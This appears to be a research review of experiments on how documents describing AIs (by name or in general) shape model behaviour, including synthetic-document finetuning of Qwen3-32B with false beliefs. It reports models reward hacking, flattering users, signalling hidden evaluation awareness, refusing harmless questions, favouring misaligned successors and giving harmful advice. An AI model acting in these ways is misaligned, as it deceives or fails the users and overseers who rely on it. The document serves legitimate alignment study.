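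Hu and colleagues also tested models that had to answer political questions immediately, without written reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku was still more likely to give the answer that suited the user's politics if it had earlier been trained on documents in which Claude reward hacks. Models are very poor at combining newly learned facts without written reasoning, so this result slightly favours the view that the documents affected Haiku without it using the name to link them to itself.

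The effects weakened when the documents were followed by more realistic training. The worst behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, had been rare to begin with (0.09% of attempts, against 0.02% without the documents), and this training removed nearly all of the increase. Smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery remained after some kinds of training, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning. A model normally learns its name during assistant training, so an effect that depended on the name might have grown at this stage. But the same training also teaches good behaviour directly, which could hide that growth.

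### Documents about AI in general

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and used documents about AI systems in general. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs take the aligned option in one model's documents and the misaligned option in the other's.

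The test asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The prompt for pretrained models began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", so it supplied an identity but no name. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about aligned AIs reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about misaligned AIs instead raised it to 51%.

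The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of the questions behind these figures, so a model could do well by memorizing what AIs do in a particular scenario. They therefore held back 1,503 questions from a different source. On these, the documents about aligned AIs still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the documents about misaligned AIs had no effect.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same assistant training and tested them again, with and without a line in the prompt identifying them as AI assistants. This is close to a comparison of prompted and trained identity, except that the identity is "AI assistant" rather than a name. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the main set of questions.

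| Training data | Instructions only | "You are an AI assistant." |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 13.2% | 12.4% |

Without the identity line, the documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate by 21.7 percentage points compared with ordinary text. With the line, they lowered it by 28.6 points. So about

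21.7 / 28.6 ≈ 0.76

or three-quarters of the effect remained when the prompt didn't tell the model that it was an AI. Assistant training may have supplied the identity instead. But the questions themselves also supply it, because a reader who is designing "your successor model" must be an AI. Removing one line from the prompt therefore doesn't leave the model to rely on its weights alone.

The line made the model trained on ordinary text choose the misaligned option more often but barely affected the one trained on little text about AI. This would make sense if the line led models to apply descriptions of AIs from their training text, since many of those descriptions are of AIs going wrong. The third row doesn't fit this explanation, because the model trained on the most text about misaligned AIs should have responded most to the line, and it didn't respond at all. Tice and colleagues trained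 each version only once, so some of these differences may be accidents of training.

### Tests less like the documents

The questions in *Alignment Pretraining* closely resemble the scenarios in its documents. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a larger model on the same documents and tested it in situations less like those the documents describe. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and assistant training. The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, training one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

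On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In ordinary chat, however, both copies trained on documents about AIs behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

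If the model had taken the documents to describe itself, the two sets should have pushed it in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment problems more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the documents taught the model which issues matter, and later training shaped how it responded to them. The researchers call the results preliminary, and 340 million tokens of a single kind of document may have been too few. Still, the results are a reason not to treat success on multiple-choice questions as evidence that a model has adopted a description as its own.

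In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a description can lose its influence very easily. Their documents describe how dispatchers of trading ships choose between candidates for a voyage. In one version dispatchers follow a charter, and in the other they maximise profit. The model then trained on 8,192 examples of the task, none with a system prompt, in which both motives led to the same choice. The model could connect the documents to the task without a name, because the prompt gave it a dispatcher's job.

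When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit. In conversation, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, models sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the more profitable option. In those cases the models had retrieved the description, so a failure to retrieve it can't explain why they didn't follow it.

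Examples of the behaviour also mattered when nothing contradicted the charter. Two of its seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the finetuning examples. The documents raised one model's compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing a dispatcher obeying the two clauses with documents that only described that behaviour. Pangolin's case is harder still, because the model must learn from a description alone and apply it in a conversation unrelated to Pangolin.

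### Links that bypass the name

A model can act on a description in at least two ways when the prompt doesn't include the model's name. The model may associate the description with a broad category, such as "AI assistant", that it already applies to itself. Or training may tie the described behaviour directly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The strongest evidence that models form such links comes from finetuning on stories that contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The characters' names changed from story to story. Another model then played a user who asked the finetuned model for advice on topics such as medicine and home safety, and either stayed polite or became rude.

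GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%. The model shared no name with the characters and had never learned to identify as human, so it must have generalised from what the characters were like rather than from a shared identity.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of stories. In the stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. In ordinary chat, the model talked about bees more often, but it shifted towards crows when a system prompt made it unhelpful and dismissive. A system prompt can therefore determine which learned behaviour a model shows by changing its manner, without using any name from training.

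Unlike the sentences about Pangolin, these stories show the behaviour instead of stating it. In the main experiments, the model also learned to write each story as its own reply to a user, which may have strengthened the link with the assistant. But another experiment in *Story Imprinting* suggests that models can go beyond what the characters do. In its stories, a character's body language shows a dislike of spreadsheets, though the character never mentions this dislike and gives good advice about spreadsheets. After training, the model was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

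Direct training can also make a habit largely independent of a name, even if the model first encountered the habit in descriptions of a named AI. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. The researchers then tested the same weights with no system prompt and with one that identified the model as an X100.

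| Type of question | No system prompt | Prompt identifies the model as X100 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.4% | 99.9% |
| SG-Bench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 7.7% | 14.8% |

The original Qwen model produced the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers to each set of questions. On the first two sets, including the name in the prompt made little difference to how often the trained model produced the sign. But after training the model on the documents and before testing it, Donnelly and colleagues had also trained it on example answers, which contained the sign when they answered benchmark questions but not when they answered users' requests. The model could have learned from these examples to add the sign when answering anything that looked like an exam question,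 whether or not it took itself to be an X100. The name made a large relative difference on the safety questions, where the model almost never produced the sign without it.

### Working out a name from behaviour

A model might also infer its identity from its own earlier replies. If it has learned that Pangolin answers in German, and its earlier replies are in German, it can infer that it is Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the observations.

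The researchers trained the models on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, but gave no examples of their replies. They borrowed two from Berglund and colleagues: Pangolin, and Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. The third, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. In the first experiment, the prompt contained a conversation in which the model appeared to have answered in one of these ways. A user then asked for its name and how it behaved. The prompt didn't describe any of the chatbots, so the model had to recall the descriptions from training.

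After one or more German answers, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time and as Axolotl, the next most common answer, less than 1% of the time. With no earlier answers, it still called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, which is surprisingly high for a model that had learned about Pangolin only from descriptions. This may be because the model was trained to answer questions about just three chatbots, and a question about names and behaviour is similar.

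The German answers therefore added at least 35 percentage points. But GPT-4o didn't recognise itself as Albatross from wrong answers, and seeing itself use words that began with vowels made it less likely to say that it was Axolotl. GPT-4o mini didn't recognise itself as any of the three chatbots. Imran and colleagues note that "Pangolin" takes fewer tokens to write than the other names, but this can't fully explain the better result for Pangolin, because GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

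In the second experiment, the model learned Axolotl's habit by finetuning, so neither the description nor any example was in the prompt. The researchers trained it in seven rounds of 50 answers each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each answer began with vowels, and by the last round more than 90% did. A copy of GPT-4o that had already learned the descriptions of the chatbots needed four rounds before half of its words began with vowels, while a copy that hadn't learned them needed all seven. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

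The first copy said it was Axolotl most often after the second round, then less and less often, and from the sixth round it said so less often than before the finetuning began. Yet from the fourth round on, its answers were significantly more like Axolotl's than the other copy's were. If it was faster because it had worked out that it was Axolotl, it should have kept saying so as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training, but even then, it no longer needed to be able to give the name to show the behaviour.

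They propose two mechanisms. In the first, the model takes separate steps inside the network, from German replies to the description "answers in German" and from there to Pangolin. In the second, training on the descriptions brings a chatbot's name and its description close together in the model's internal space:

‖*φ*(name) − *φ*(description)‖ < *ε*

Here *φ* gives the vector that represents each item, and *ε* is a small distance. Anything that activates the description then also activates the name, without a separate lookup. The same closeness could help the model get from a name to a behaviour.

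Imran and colleagues point out that the two mechanisms should differ on less direct questions, though they did not test this. A model that reasons in steps, unlike one that has only learned to associate the name with the description, could say which chatbot would *not* have given the replies, or whether it is named after an amphibian, as Axolotl is.

### Changing the name in the documents

The most useful control for all these experiments would be to change only the name. Suppose a model already calls itself Pangolin when the prompt is empty. Researchers could train one copy on documents that say Pangolin answers in German, and another on the same documents with the name Aardvark throughout. They would then ask both copies about the weather, with no system prompt. If *D* is the increase in German replies after training, the part that depends on the name is

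*D*(Pangolin documents) − *D*(Aardvark documents)

A difference near zero would mean that the model applies the description to assistants in general. A large difference would show that the name matters, but not whether it matters during training or when the model answers. The model might look up "Pangolin" each time it answers, or training on documents about Pangolin might have tied German directly to the assistant's replies because the weights already linked the assistant with that name.

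As a second test, the researchers could train the model on the Pangolin documents, then teach it to call itself Aardvark and ask about the weather again.

| How the model uses the description | German after the Pangolin documents | German after the Aardvark documents | German after the Pangolin documents and a change of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks up its name, then the habit | Yes | No | No |
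| It applies the habit to all AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a direct link formed through its own name | Yes | No | Yes |

The extra training used to teach a new name might itself damage the habit, so another copy should get the same amount of extra training with its old name. The comparison also assumes that the model answers in German after reading about Pangolin. If it doesn't, none of the three routes is working.

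Two existing results are close to the Aardvark condition. One of the documents that Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both used is about two fictional AIs, a monitor called Astra and a companion called Quill. The models in those experiments were neither Astra nor Quill, so for documents like this one, the effect on multiple-choice answers can't have depended on matching names. It probably depended on Astra, Quill and the model all being AIs.

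Tice and colleagues also trained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was an invented token. When the prompt told the model that it was this entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This suggests that a description can attach to a new identity given in the prompt. But the model's training text had also been filtered to remove most discussion of AI, and filtering alone had reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. The stories also differed from the documents in the main experiment, so the two results don't show what changing only the name would do.

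A later replication of the reward-hacking result used a Qwen3 model and varied what the system prompt said about the model's identity, which the measurements of PRISM-4's behaviours had not done.

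## One finetuned model tested under five system prompts

That replication comes from *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note posted online in 2026. No other experiment appears to come as close to comparing a prompted identity with a trained one. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about Qwen3's supposed mistakes and habits. They then questioned the finetuned model under different system prompts. Some prompts identified the model as Qwen, one identified it as Claude, and one condition had no system prompt.

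The researchers were instead asking what the network does when Qwen3 answers a user. Under the "predictor hypothesis", the network predicts what a character called Qwen3 would write, including any mistakes the character would make. Under the "just-persona" hypothesis, the network is the character and pursues its aims with everything it knows. The researchers would prefer the second to be true, because a predictor behind the character could have values of its own that are hard to know or shape. Anthropic says it is an open question whether assistants have any such source of agency outside their persona.

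To illustrate the test, the researchers imagine training the model on documents in which Qwen3 believes that chlorine gas is safe, although it is harmful. A predictor told that it is Qwen3 would call the gas safe, but if told that it is Claude, it would call the gas harmful. A model that simply is Qwen3, and doesn't want to hurt anyone, would call the gas harmful in both cases. The real experiments used more obscure claims.

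The same design suits the comparison between prompt and weights, because the description is always in the weights and only the source of the name varies. The Claude prompt is a control that shows how much the answers change for reasons unrelated to being Qwen.

### Documents, prompts and questions

The main example concerns the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase, which needs lipoic acid to work. The researchers generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, in which Qwen wrongly believes that the enzyme doesn't need the acid. They used Slocum and colleagues' method with minor changes and added two ordinary web documents for each synthetic one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in a model's internal activity, and that mixing in pretraining text reduces them. The researchers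 trained the model on the mixture once using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

The training included no examples of Qwen making the mistake, which is an advantage over the experiments with PRISM-4 and X100.

The researchers distinguish two things the model might learn. The documents assert the meta-belief, which is that Qwen holds a certain false belief. A model shows the direct-belief if it answers as though the false claim were true, for example by telling a user that the enzyme works without lipoic acid. The documents also give the correct biochemistry, so a model that learns them well has a reason to adopt the direct-belief only if it takes itself to be Qwen or is trying to answer as Qwen would.

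There were five conditions:

| Condition | What the system prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Qwen | "You are Qwen3, a large language model created by Alibaba Cloud", plus a line calling it a helpful assistant |
| Claude | The same text with the names Claude and Anthropic |
| Role-play | An instruction to think hard about what Qwen3 would do and then do it |
| Long | Several paragraphs about Qwen's products, abilities, safety rules, tone and honesty |
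| None | No system prompt |

The researchers think the long prompt resembles those that companies use in real products. In the last condition, the model received no name because, according to Qwen's documentation, models from Qwen3 onwards have no default system message.

For each claim, the researchers asked eight questions about the meta-belief and eight about the direct-belief, and sampled four answers to each. A language model graded every answer from 1 to 10. The direct-belief score for one claim under one prompt is thus the average of 8 × 4 = 32 answers. Ambiguous or self-contradictory answers got a 5 or 6, so a middling average could mean that the model hedged or that half its answers were firmly right and half firmly wrong.

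### Lipoic acid

The model showed the meta-belief under all five prompts. When a user asked which AI model gets this enzyme wrong, it named Qwen, even when the system prompt called it Claude. How often it showed the direct-belief, by giving the false answer itself, depended on the prompt. It did so most often when told to role-play as Qwen, less often with the Qwen prompt or the long prompt, and least often with the Claude prompt or no prompt.

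The researchers printed some of the most extreme answers. Asked whether the enzyme can function without lipoic acid, the model with the Qwen prompt replied "True" and invented recent research showing that a cluster of modified cysteines performs the acid's function. With the Claude prompt, it replied "False" and correctly explained what the acid does. In another conversation, the same model with the same Qwen prompt described the mistake in the third person, as an error that Qwen models make, and contrasted it with established biochemistry.

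If *S* is the direct-belief score under a given prompt, one can estimate the effect of each source of identity by comparing it with the Claude prompt:

prompted identity: *S*(Qwen) − *S*(Claude)

trained identity: *S*(none) − *S*(Claude)

For lipoic acid, the first difference was clearly positive. The second was apparently close to zero, since according to the researchers' summary, the model acted as though it held the false belief only when the prompt referred to Qwen. A neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", would have been a better baseline, because a model that takes itself to be Claude may correct Qwen's mistakes more firmly than it otherwise would. One of the printed answers under the Claude prompt does warn the user that some Qwen models get a fact wrong. But this bias would make both differences look larger than they are, so it can't explain why the trained identity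 had so little effect.

Written reasoning slowed the effect. With the two prompts that tell the model it is Qwen, the direct-belief score reached a given level within 500 training steps when the model answered immediately, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach that level when the model reasoned first. The name was already in the prompt, so the model didn't need written reasoning to retrieve it, and reasoning may have given it time to recall the correct biochemistry.

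### Eight other false beliefs

The researchers repeated the experiment with other claims, some of which could hurt a user who believed them.

| False belief attributed to Qwen | Harmful? | Direct-belief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid | No | Higher with prompts that name Qwen |
| Carbonic anhydrase, another enzyme, uses magnesium (it uses zinc) | No | Higher with prompts that name Qwen |
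| An obscure misconception about carnitine | No | Higher with prompts that name Qwen |
| A misconception about haemoglobin | No | Low even with the Qwen prompts |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from space | No | As high with the Claude prompt as with the Qwen prompts |
| Nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions | Yes | Lower than for harmless claims |
| A misconception about diethyl ether | Yes | Low |
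| A misconception about hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Low |
| Eating Tide Pods (capsules of laundry detergent) is safe | Yes | Very low except when role-playing |

Only three of the five harmless claims clearly produced the expected pattern. The haemoglobin result has no obvious explanation. The Great Wall result is easier to explain, because the misconception is famous and must have appeared many times in the pretraining data. Training on thousands more documents about it may have made the model more likely to repeat it under any name. Without the Claude prompt as a control, this result would have looked like another case of the model acting on a description of Qwen.

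The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker for harmful claims because whatever predicts Qwen has values of its own, like an actor who refuses certain lines. The harmful claims may also have been less plausible, but the researchers doubt this explanation, because earlier work with synthetic documents found that plausibility usually matters little and their own claims were milder than some that Slocum and colleagues had tried. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), however, reports that the method fails more often when a belief is implausible. Still, the model in this study only had to believe that Qwen thinks Tide Pods are safe to eat, not that they are safe, and its meta-belief scores suggest it had little trouble with that kind of claim.

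A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation. Developers train models heavily not to give dangerous advice, so the network might predict what Qwen would say and then suppress the answer. The reader proposed testing traits that no developer would have bothered to suppress, such as a favourite colour. Honesty training could have a similar effect on the harmless claims, because they contradict facts the model has learned. Pangolin's habit of answering in German avoids both problems, because those answers can be true and safe. Experiments on false beliefs may therefore understate how readily a model would act on an ordinary description.

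### Refusals, a name and flattery

The researchers also trained the model on documents about Qwen's habits, including a set claiming that Qwen uses the name "Thorne" very often. The model showed this habit only when told that it was Qwen. This result is the closest to what the reader had asked for, and to Pangolin, because using a particular name is neither dishonest nor dangerous.

In another set, Qwen refuses harmless questions about China. The trained model did so more often when told that it was Qwen. In one example, a user asked what gifts to bring to a funeral in Beijing. The model declined as Qwen, saying that the question touched on sensitive cultural and political matters, but as Claude it suggested snacks, tea or a donation to charity.

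The replication of Hu and colleagues' work used two sets of documents, one claiming that Qwen reward hacks more than other models and the other claiming that it reward hacks less. The researchers measured how far the model adjusted its political answers to please the user. With the Qwen prompt, these adjustments increased after the first set and decreased after the second. With the Claude prompt, they were about the same after both. The name therefore mattered in the replication, at least for the short prompts. Hu and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did because they had not varied the model's identity.

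The long prompt also tells the model that it is Qwen, yet in both experiments the model scored about the same with it as with no system prompt. Naming Qwen apparently had more influence in a one-line prompt than among many other instructions. The long prompt's rules about honesty and balance may also have counteracted the documents. If real products use prompts like the long one, results from the short Qwen prompt may overstate how much a learned description would affect them.

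### Applying a cutoff date

One experiment required a longer inference. The researchers trained the model on documents explaining what a knowledge cutoff is (the date after which a model has no training data) and stating, correctly, that Qwen3's is October 2024. They also taught it facts about later events, such as Mark Carney's victory in the 2025 Canadian election. A model that took itself to be Qwen could infer that it shouldn't know about the election and refuse to answer questions about it. To make that inference, it would have to recall its cutoff and the date of the election and compare them.

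| System prompt | Questions refused after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Qwen | 5% |
| Long | 6% |
| Role-play | 17% |

The order is what one would expect if the name helped, but the differences are small. To establish at the usual 5% significance level that a rate of 5% differs from one of 2%, the researchers would need about

(1.96 / 0.03)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 290

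independent answers under each prompt. They list only 11 facts, and repeated answers about the same fact aren't independent. They also counted every refusal, including those that didn't mention the cutoff.

The 6% for the long prompt is even harder to interpret. That prompt gives Qwen's cutoff as January 2025, which contradicts the documents, and tells the model to acknowledge its limits when asked about later news. Some of the 6% may come from the model following this instruction.

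Before training on the facts, the model refused 36% to 56% of the questions. Most of the fall in refusals must be due to something other than identity. The researchers attribute it to the model having learned the answers, but the training may also have made the model less willing to admit ignorance. They found that after training on synthetic documents about one new fact, the model became more confident about other facts it had never learned, without becoming more accurate. This effect would reduce refusals under every prompt and could hide some of the effect of the name.

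### The same documents in the context

The researchers also put the description in the context instead of the weights. The user's first message contained a random selection of the documents, up to 30,000 tokens, and a trivial question about them, such as whether they were all in English. The second message asked about the enzyme. 30,000 tokens is about 30 documents of average length, compared with the 20,000 documents used in training.

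The model showed the meta-belief but not the direct-belief under all five system prompts, and changing the prompt affected neither. This is surprising because the task requires no lookup when the prompt also includes "You are Qwen3". The model could report Qwen's mistake, so it had evidently learned the content of the documents. A failure to find the description therefore can't explain why the model didn't act on it.

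One possible reason is that safety training teaches models not to adopt strange behaviour from the context. Another is that it is awkward for a user to send a pile of documents about the model's failings and then ask about one of them. Slocum and colleagues found a related effect in training, where putting the documents in a chat format was the only change they tried that completely stopped models from taking up the facts. They suggest that models may be less critical of text formatted like pretraining data. Their Llama model rated many of the documents as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

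Sutradhar and Roger finetuned a model on documents with the relevant fact stated in the system prompt. Afterwards, it held to facts in its prompt more firmly than a model without this training, though it still gave them up when a user kept pushing back. How a model treats a description in its context therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat such text. The Qwen researchers suggest placing the documents outside both the user's and the assistant's turns, which would at least avoid the odd situation of a user supplying them.

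Habits were easier to change this way than beliefs, and the researchers report that documents in the context could alter what Qwen tended to do. But with the documents about refusing questions on China, the system prompt made little difference, and the Claude prompt scored higher than the Qwen prompt. If the model had matched its own name to the one in the documents, the Qwen prompt should have scored higher. The refusals may instead have served as a cue for how to answer in that conversation, whichever identity the system prompt gave the model.

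### Why the researchers call the result negative

The researchers had thought the model might adopt the false beliefs much more strongly than it did. It learned very well that Qwen makes a certain mistake, but when told it was Qwen, it made the mistake only some of the time, and even less often if the mistake could hurt someone. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B is to some extent a predictor, but that "just being Qwen3" is mostly the better description.

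This result is negative for the predictor hypothesis and more mixed for prompted identity. With the Qwen prompt, the model changed its answers on several claims and habits, using a description it had learned only from documents. But it often failed to use that description even when the prompt gave the name and only one lookup was needed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that beliefs taught through synthetic documents remain open to doubts about role-playing and context, which are hard to separate here. The highest direct-belief scores came from the prompt that openly asked for role-play, and the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as a milder request to role-play.

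The training method may also have produced some of the measured effect. The researchers suspect that training on synthetic documents makes a model more inclined to simulate characters, though they describe their evidence as weak. If they are right, an assistant that had read about itself in ordinary pretraining data might respond less to its name than this one did. The study is a blog post and covers only one model. The researchers want to repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B, where they think the effects might be stronger, especially for longer inferences such as the one about cutoff dates.

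### Whether the model takes itself to be Qwen without a prompt

The comparison between the Qwen prompt and no prompt is a fair test of trained identity only if the model has one, and some evidence suggests it does. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* notes that Qwen3 models can name their creator correctly without the default prompt that Qwen2.5 models had. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, several Qwen models gave a wrong name only when asked in Chinese. But *Who do LLMs self identify as* includes an Alibaba model that answers in English that Anthropic made it.

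These results describe models as their developers released them. Finetuning can make a model less likely to give the name it was trained to use, even when the new data never mentions a name. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,000 everyday questions with answers by Claude Sonnet 4, after removing all references to AI models and companies. The model then claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers to identity questions, up from 0.6%. Finetuning on answers written by people raised the rate to only 4.0%. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in a crude "caveman" style, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models tested, so the models had mostly inferred the name from the writing style.

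The Qwen3-32B experiment may not have had this effect, because it trained the model on documents rather than chat answers. But the training included thousands of texts that discuss Qwen in the third person as an AI that makes mistakes, and the post doesn't report checking what the model called itself afterwards.

The model may also have a name without relying on it, as GPT-4o may have done in the word-association test. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which also studied Qwen3-32B, among other models, found that the assistant persona draws on many kinds of character. With no system prompt, the model might therefore answer chemistry questions as a generic helpful assistant, regardless of what it has read about Qwen.

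Results from the Qwen model that sometimes called itself Claude support the same conclusion. Researchers asked it 20 sensitive questions about China and found that it had not adopted Claude's positions. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on the subject, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 hedged every time. This is a weak test, because the model claimed to be Claude less than half the time and Alibaba had probably trained it directly on such topics. It may also have known little about what Claude says about Taiwan.

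The Qwen3-32B post's meta-belief questions could have helped to show which step fails. Most name Qwen or ask about AI models in general, but the list also includes "What factual errors do you make about metalloenzyme chemistry?" If the model, with no system prompt, admits to confusing zinc with magnesium, it has connected itself with Qwen, and any failure must come later, when it has to act on the description. If it attributes the error to Qwen when asked about AI in general but denies making it when asked about "you", it has probably failed at the first lookup, connecting itself with Qwen. The post doesn't report the answers to these questions separately from the rest of the meta-belief score.

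## Whether "You are X" works as a fact or as an instruction

Qwen3-32B gave the false answers it had learned to expect from Qwen more often when its system prompt said "You are Qwen3" than when it had no system prompt. The model may have used the line as a fact, which gave it its own name so it didn't have to recall it. Or it may have read the line as an instruction to behave as Qwen3 would. A third possibility is that a system prompt works by recreating the conditions of earlier training, in which case its meaning might hardly matter.

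More than one of these could be true, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the prompt. In this table, a prompt is effective if it makes the model act on what it has learned about the AI called X.

| Change to "You are X" | If it saves a lookup | If it is an instruction | If it recreates training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to role-play as X | About as effective, since the name is still there | At least as effective, and probably more | Less effective, unless training included the same request |
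| Give a false name | Less effective than the true name, if the model already knows its own | As effective as the true name | Not very effective, unless training prompts used the false name |
| Paraphrase it | As effective | As effective | Less effective |
| Remove it | Still effective if the model can recall its name unaided | Not effective, however well the model knows its name | Effective if training had no prompt either |

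The last column applies best to habits that a model learned from examples with a fixed prompt above them. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, the "You are Pangolin" format worked best with the largest model, and the training demonstrations used the same format. Qwen3-32B learned about Qwen from documents with no system prompt, so "You are Qwen3" can't have recreated that stage of its training, only an earlier one.

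### Reasons to think it is an instruction

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* calls role-playing a very plausible explanation for its results. It cites Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which allows a company to have Claude act as a custom assistant with a different name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". A model trained on this principle learns that a name in the system prompt often means it should play a role. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 similarly, the model might treat "You are Qwen3" as a role to play too.

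The role-play prompt produced the most false answers, as this explanation predicts. But it also included the instruction to "think carefully and hard about what Qwen3 will do", which might help the model recall facts about Qwen3 as well as encourage it to act on them. A fairer comparison would use the plain "You are Qwen3" prompt with an added request to recall those facts.

One way to tell whether a model treats a statement in its prompt as a fact or as an instruction is to check whether it mentions the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted a model as believing a fact in its prompt only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model met this standard 9% of the time. After finetuning on documents about 100 false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt, it met the standard for new facts 65% of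 the time. With 10,000 facts, the rate rose to 86%. The finetuned model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something before using it, which Sutradhar and Roger describe as treating the fact as an instruction.

The same check would work for names. A model that reasons "The prompt says I am Pangolin, so I should answer in German" is probably complying with a request. But a model can learn not to mention the prompt, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding it for this makes their measure harder to trust. So they also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's middle layers. They found these words when the original model read a false fact, but not when the finetuned model did. Researchers could look for the same signs of doubt in a model that has just read a false name.

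### When the prompt gives a false name

Giving a model another assistant's name creates a conflict between its prompt and its weights. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested this on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with its word-association task. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the model's real name over a rival's.

| Model and rival | Prompt gives its real name | Prompt gives the rival's name |
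|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

For GPT-4o, a false name was at least as effective as the true one, which favours the instruction explanation. However, GPT-4o had shown no preference for its own name without a prompt, so the false name may have had no existing preference to overcome. Gemini was an exception when its prompt said that it was GPT. Its preference didn't move to GPT, but it apparently never took on the name either. It paired words like "me" with GPT only 56% of the time, whereas it paired them with Claude 96% of the time when its prompt said that it was Claude.

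The researchers tried to rule out two other explanations. To check whether merely mentioning a name was enough to create a preference, they used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", which often strengthened the preference for the other model. To check for role-playing, they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preferences didn't change and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly, so the researchers concluded that the models weren't just playing a role. This second test is less convincing, because a model playing ChatGPT could stay biased even when told not to be.

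A false name also affected the models' practical judgements. The researchers asked for advice on hiring a marketing manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot, and each case included a detail that favoured one AI model over another. The models favoured the option linked to the name in their prompt 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated some of these experiments and told the models to be neutral, the figure was 64.9%.

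These experiments show that a model can take on a name, but they don't test whether it then recalls what it has learned about that name. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an AI the researchers had invented, so the models could have learned nothing about it. The models seem to have attached an existing preference for "me" to whatever name the prompt supplied. To act on a description of Pangolin, a model must also connect the name to a particular habit.

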